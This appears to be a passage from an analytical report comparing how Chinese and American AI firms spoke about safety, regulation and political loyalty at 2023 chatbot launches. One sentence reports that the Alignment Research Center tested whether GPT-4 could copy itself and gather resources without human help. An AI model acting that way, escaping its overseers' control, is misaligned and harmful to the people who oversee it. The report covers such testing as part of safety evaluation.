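Private companies readily accepted the first three clauses, which Lin and Milhaupt class as symbolic, and mostly avoided those that would give the party power over decisions or appointments. Private companies with politically connected directors or chief executives were more likely to add any clauses. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that private companies were mainly signalling loyalty.

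Kang, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Impression Management in Corporate Reporting*, also find a gap between words and conduct. Among Chinese listed companies from 2010 to 2021, greater textual similarity in management reports was associated with weaker social responsibility later.

Companies sometimes promise money as well as repeating official language. Zeng (2024), in *Corporate Social Responsibility in China*, describes how Alibaba and Tencent each promised 100 billion yuan over five years in response to the common prosperity campaign. The promises came after a long series of fines and new regulations. Zeng says the sum was about a third of each company's 2020 profit, but the same article gives profits of about 140 billion yuan for Alibaba and 160 billion for Tencent, which would make it 71% and 63%. Both companies chose projects that would also help their own businesses, such as selling farm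 produce through their apps. Zeng documents the promises and not the spending, but sums this large are hard to dismiss as talk.

Officials question a chatbot before launch and can hold it back, so the company has to change what the chatbot says about political topics, whether or not the company mentions socialist values in public. Symbolic compliance therefore describes the handling of political content less well than it describes the December 2024 pledge, which carries no penalties.

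### Four explanations for the wording of 2023

Companies could have had at least four reasons to say so little about safety at launch. Each leads to different expectations.

| Explanation | The company's reason | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Legal caution | An extra promise could cause trouble with the regulator or in court | Few words beyond the law's own terms, especially while approval is pending |
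| Signal of loyalty | The company wants the party's goodwill | Official slogans repeated word for word, even where no rule requires them |
| Marketing of approval | Approval makes the product look better than its rivals | Early and prominent claims of approval, which become rarer as more rivals obtain it |
| Ordinary launch content | A launch is meant to attract users | Little about severe risks in any country, whatever the law |

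Companies would still have had reason to be cautious after a launch. Sheehan told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that the CAC was still constantly testing models and changing its view of unacceptable content from day to day or week to week. He also said Chinese regulators write many rules and enforce them selectively. A company regulated this way has little to gain from promising more than it must. Investors could also punish a mistake, as when iFlytek's shares fell that October after one essay about Mao.

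### American launches in 2023

American companies did not have to get through a filing system or uphold socialist values, so their launches help test the fourth explanation. If companies everywhere leave severe risks out of launch texts, Chinese law is not needed to explain why Baidu and Alibaba did.

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The opening lines, which Willison (2023) quoted that day, mentioned safety alongside the model's exam results. OpenAI said it had spent six months aligning the model, partly with lessons from adversarial testing, and called the results its best yet, "though far from perfect". Later in the announcement, OpenAI said that experts on biological risk and international security had tested the model, and that it had trained GPT-4 to refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals. Morrison Foerster's *GPT-4 Release* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,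 said in a live demonstration that GPT-4 worked best with people who check its work.

OpenAI put most of the detail on severe risks in a separate technical document, the "system card". More than 50 outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*. Among other things, they tested whether GPT-4 could give people the information needed to develop or acquire nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023), this may be the first Silicon Valley product announcement to cite NATO's definition of weapons proliferation.

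OpenAI reported in the system card that GPT-4 without safeguards could give more detailed guidance on harmful or illegal activities than earlier models. It also said the model might make some steps of a cyberattack cheaper. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, ran early tests of whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. No Chinese company is known to have published anything comparable for a chatbot it launched that summer.

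The other two announcements covered less, and neither mentioned weapons or loss of control. When Google opened Bard to a limited number of users on 21 March, it warned that the chatbot could repeat biases and confidently state false information, and gave an example of Bard getting a houseplant's scientific name wrong. Anthropic launched Claude 2 on 11 July and said it was twice as good as the previous model at giving harmless answers in an internal test.

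All three launches came before the voluntary commitments that seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made to the White House later in July. Those commitments include testing for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, cyberattacks and control by autonomous systems. But *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released. The commitments named GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, the model that Bard used by then, as examples of released models.

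The commitments therefore cannot explain what the companies said at these launches. The companies' practice may have shaped the commitments, because OpenAI's system card covered many of the same dangers four months earlier.

It is harder to tell whether the commitments changed how companies described later models. Wang and colleagues turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 signatories on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. A company could have kept a commitment without publishing the evidence, so the scores measure disclosure more than conduct. They also do not show what a company would have published without the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they changed because of the commitments.

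The American launches support the fourth explanation on severe risks. Google and Anthropic did not mention such risks in their announcements, and OpenAI mentioned them briefly and put the rest in a document that few users would read. The launches support the explanation less well on ordinary faults and testing. All three American companies said something about errors or safety tests, while there is no record of a Chinese company doing so at launch.

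This difference may be smaller than it looks. The American texts survive in full, but most of the Chinese wording comes from news reports, which may have left out a line about accuracy. OpenAI and Anthropic had presented themselves as safety-minded from the start, so they are not typical even of American developers. The American companies were also introducing new products or models, while Baidu was ending the waiting list for a chatbot it had shown in March. Google's removal of the Bard waiting list that May would be a closer comparison.

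### Which explanations the evidence can separate

Loyalty is the weakest explanation for what companies said at the launches, because the coverage doesn't contain the slogans a loyal company would be expected to use. It explains speeches at state-backed forums better, but there it is hard to distinguish from caution. Li could have given the same moderate speech in Qufu to please officials or to avoid annoying them.

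It is also hard to tell whether companies repeat official language out of caution or for marketing, since "the authorities have approved our chatbot" is both a safe thing to say and good advertising. iFlytek's statement of 31 August is the best evidence for marketing, because the company had no launch to announce and could have kept quiet if it were only being cautious. Marketing is a weaker explanation for Baidu, which apparently did not mention its approval, though it may have thought that opening to the public first was enough publicity.

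Tencent's business launch on 7 September is a small test of whether fear of the regulator kept companies quiet about risks. Products for businesses faced less scrutiny, so if fear was the cause, Tencent should have felt freer to discuss risks. Its press release was still about parameters and data centres, which fits better with the explanation that companies were writing ordinary launch announcements. But Tencent was also waiting for approval of its public version, and may have been careful for that reason.

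Later announcements could better test whether companies mentioned regulatory approval as marketing. Hundreds of services have now registered, so approval no longer distinguishes one chatbot from another. If companies mentioned it mainly to attract customers, they should have mentioned it less as the number grew. If they mentioned it out of legal caution, they should not have cut back, because the regulator still tests the models. Counting approval claims in the original Chinese launch texts from 2023 to 2026 could show which explanation is right.
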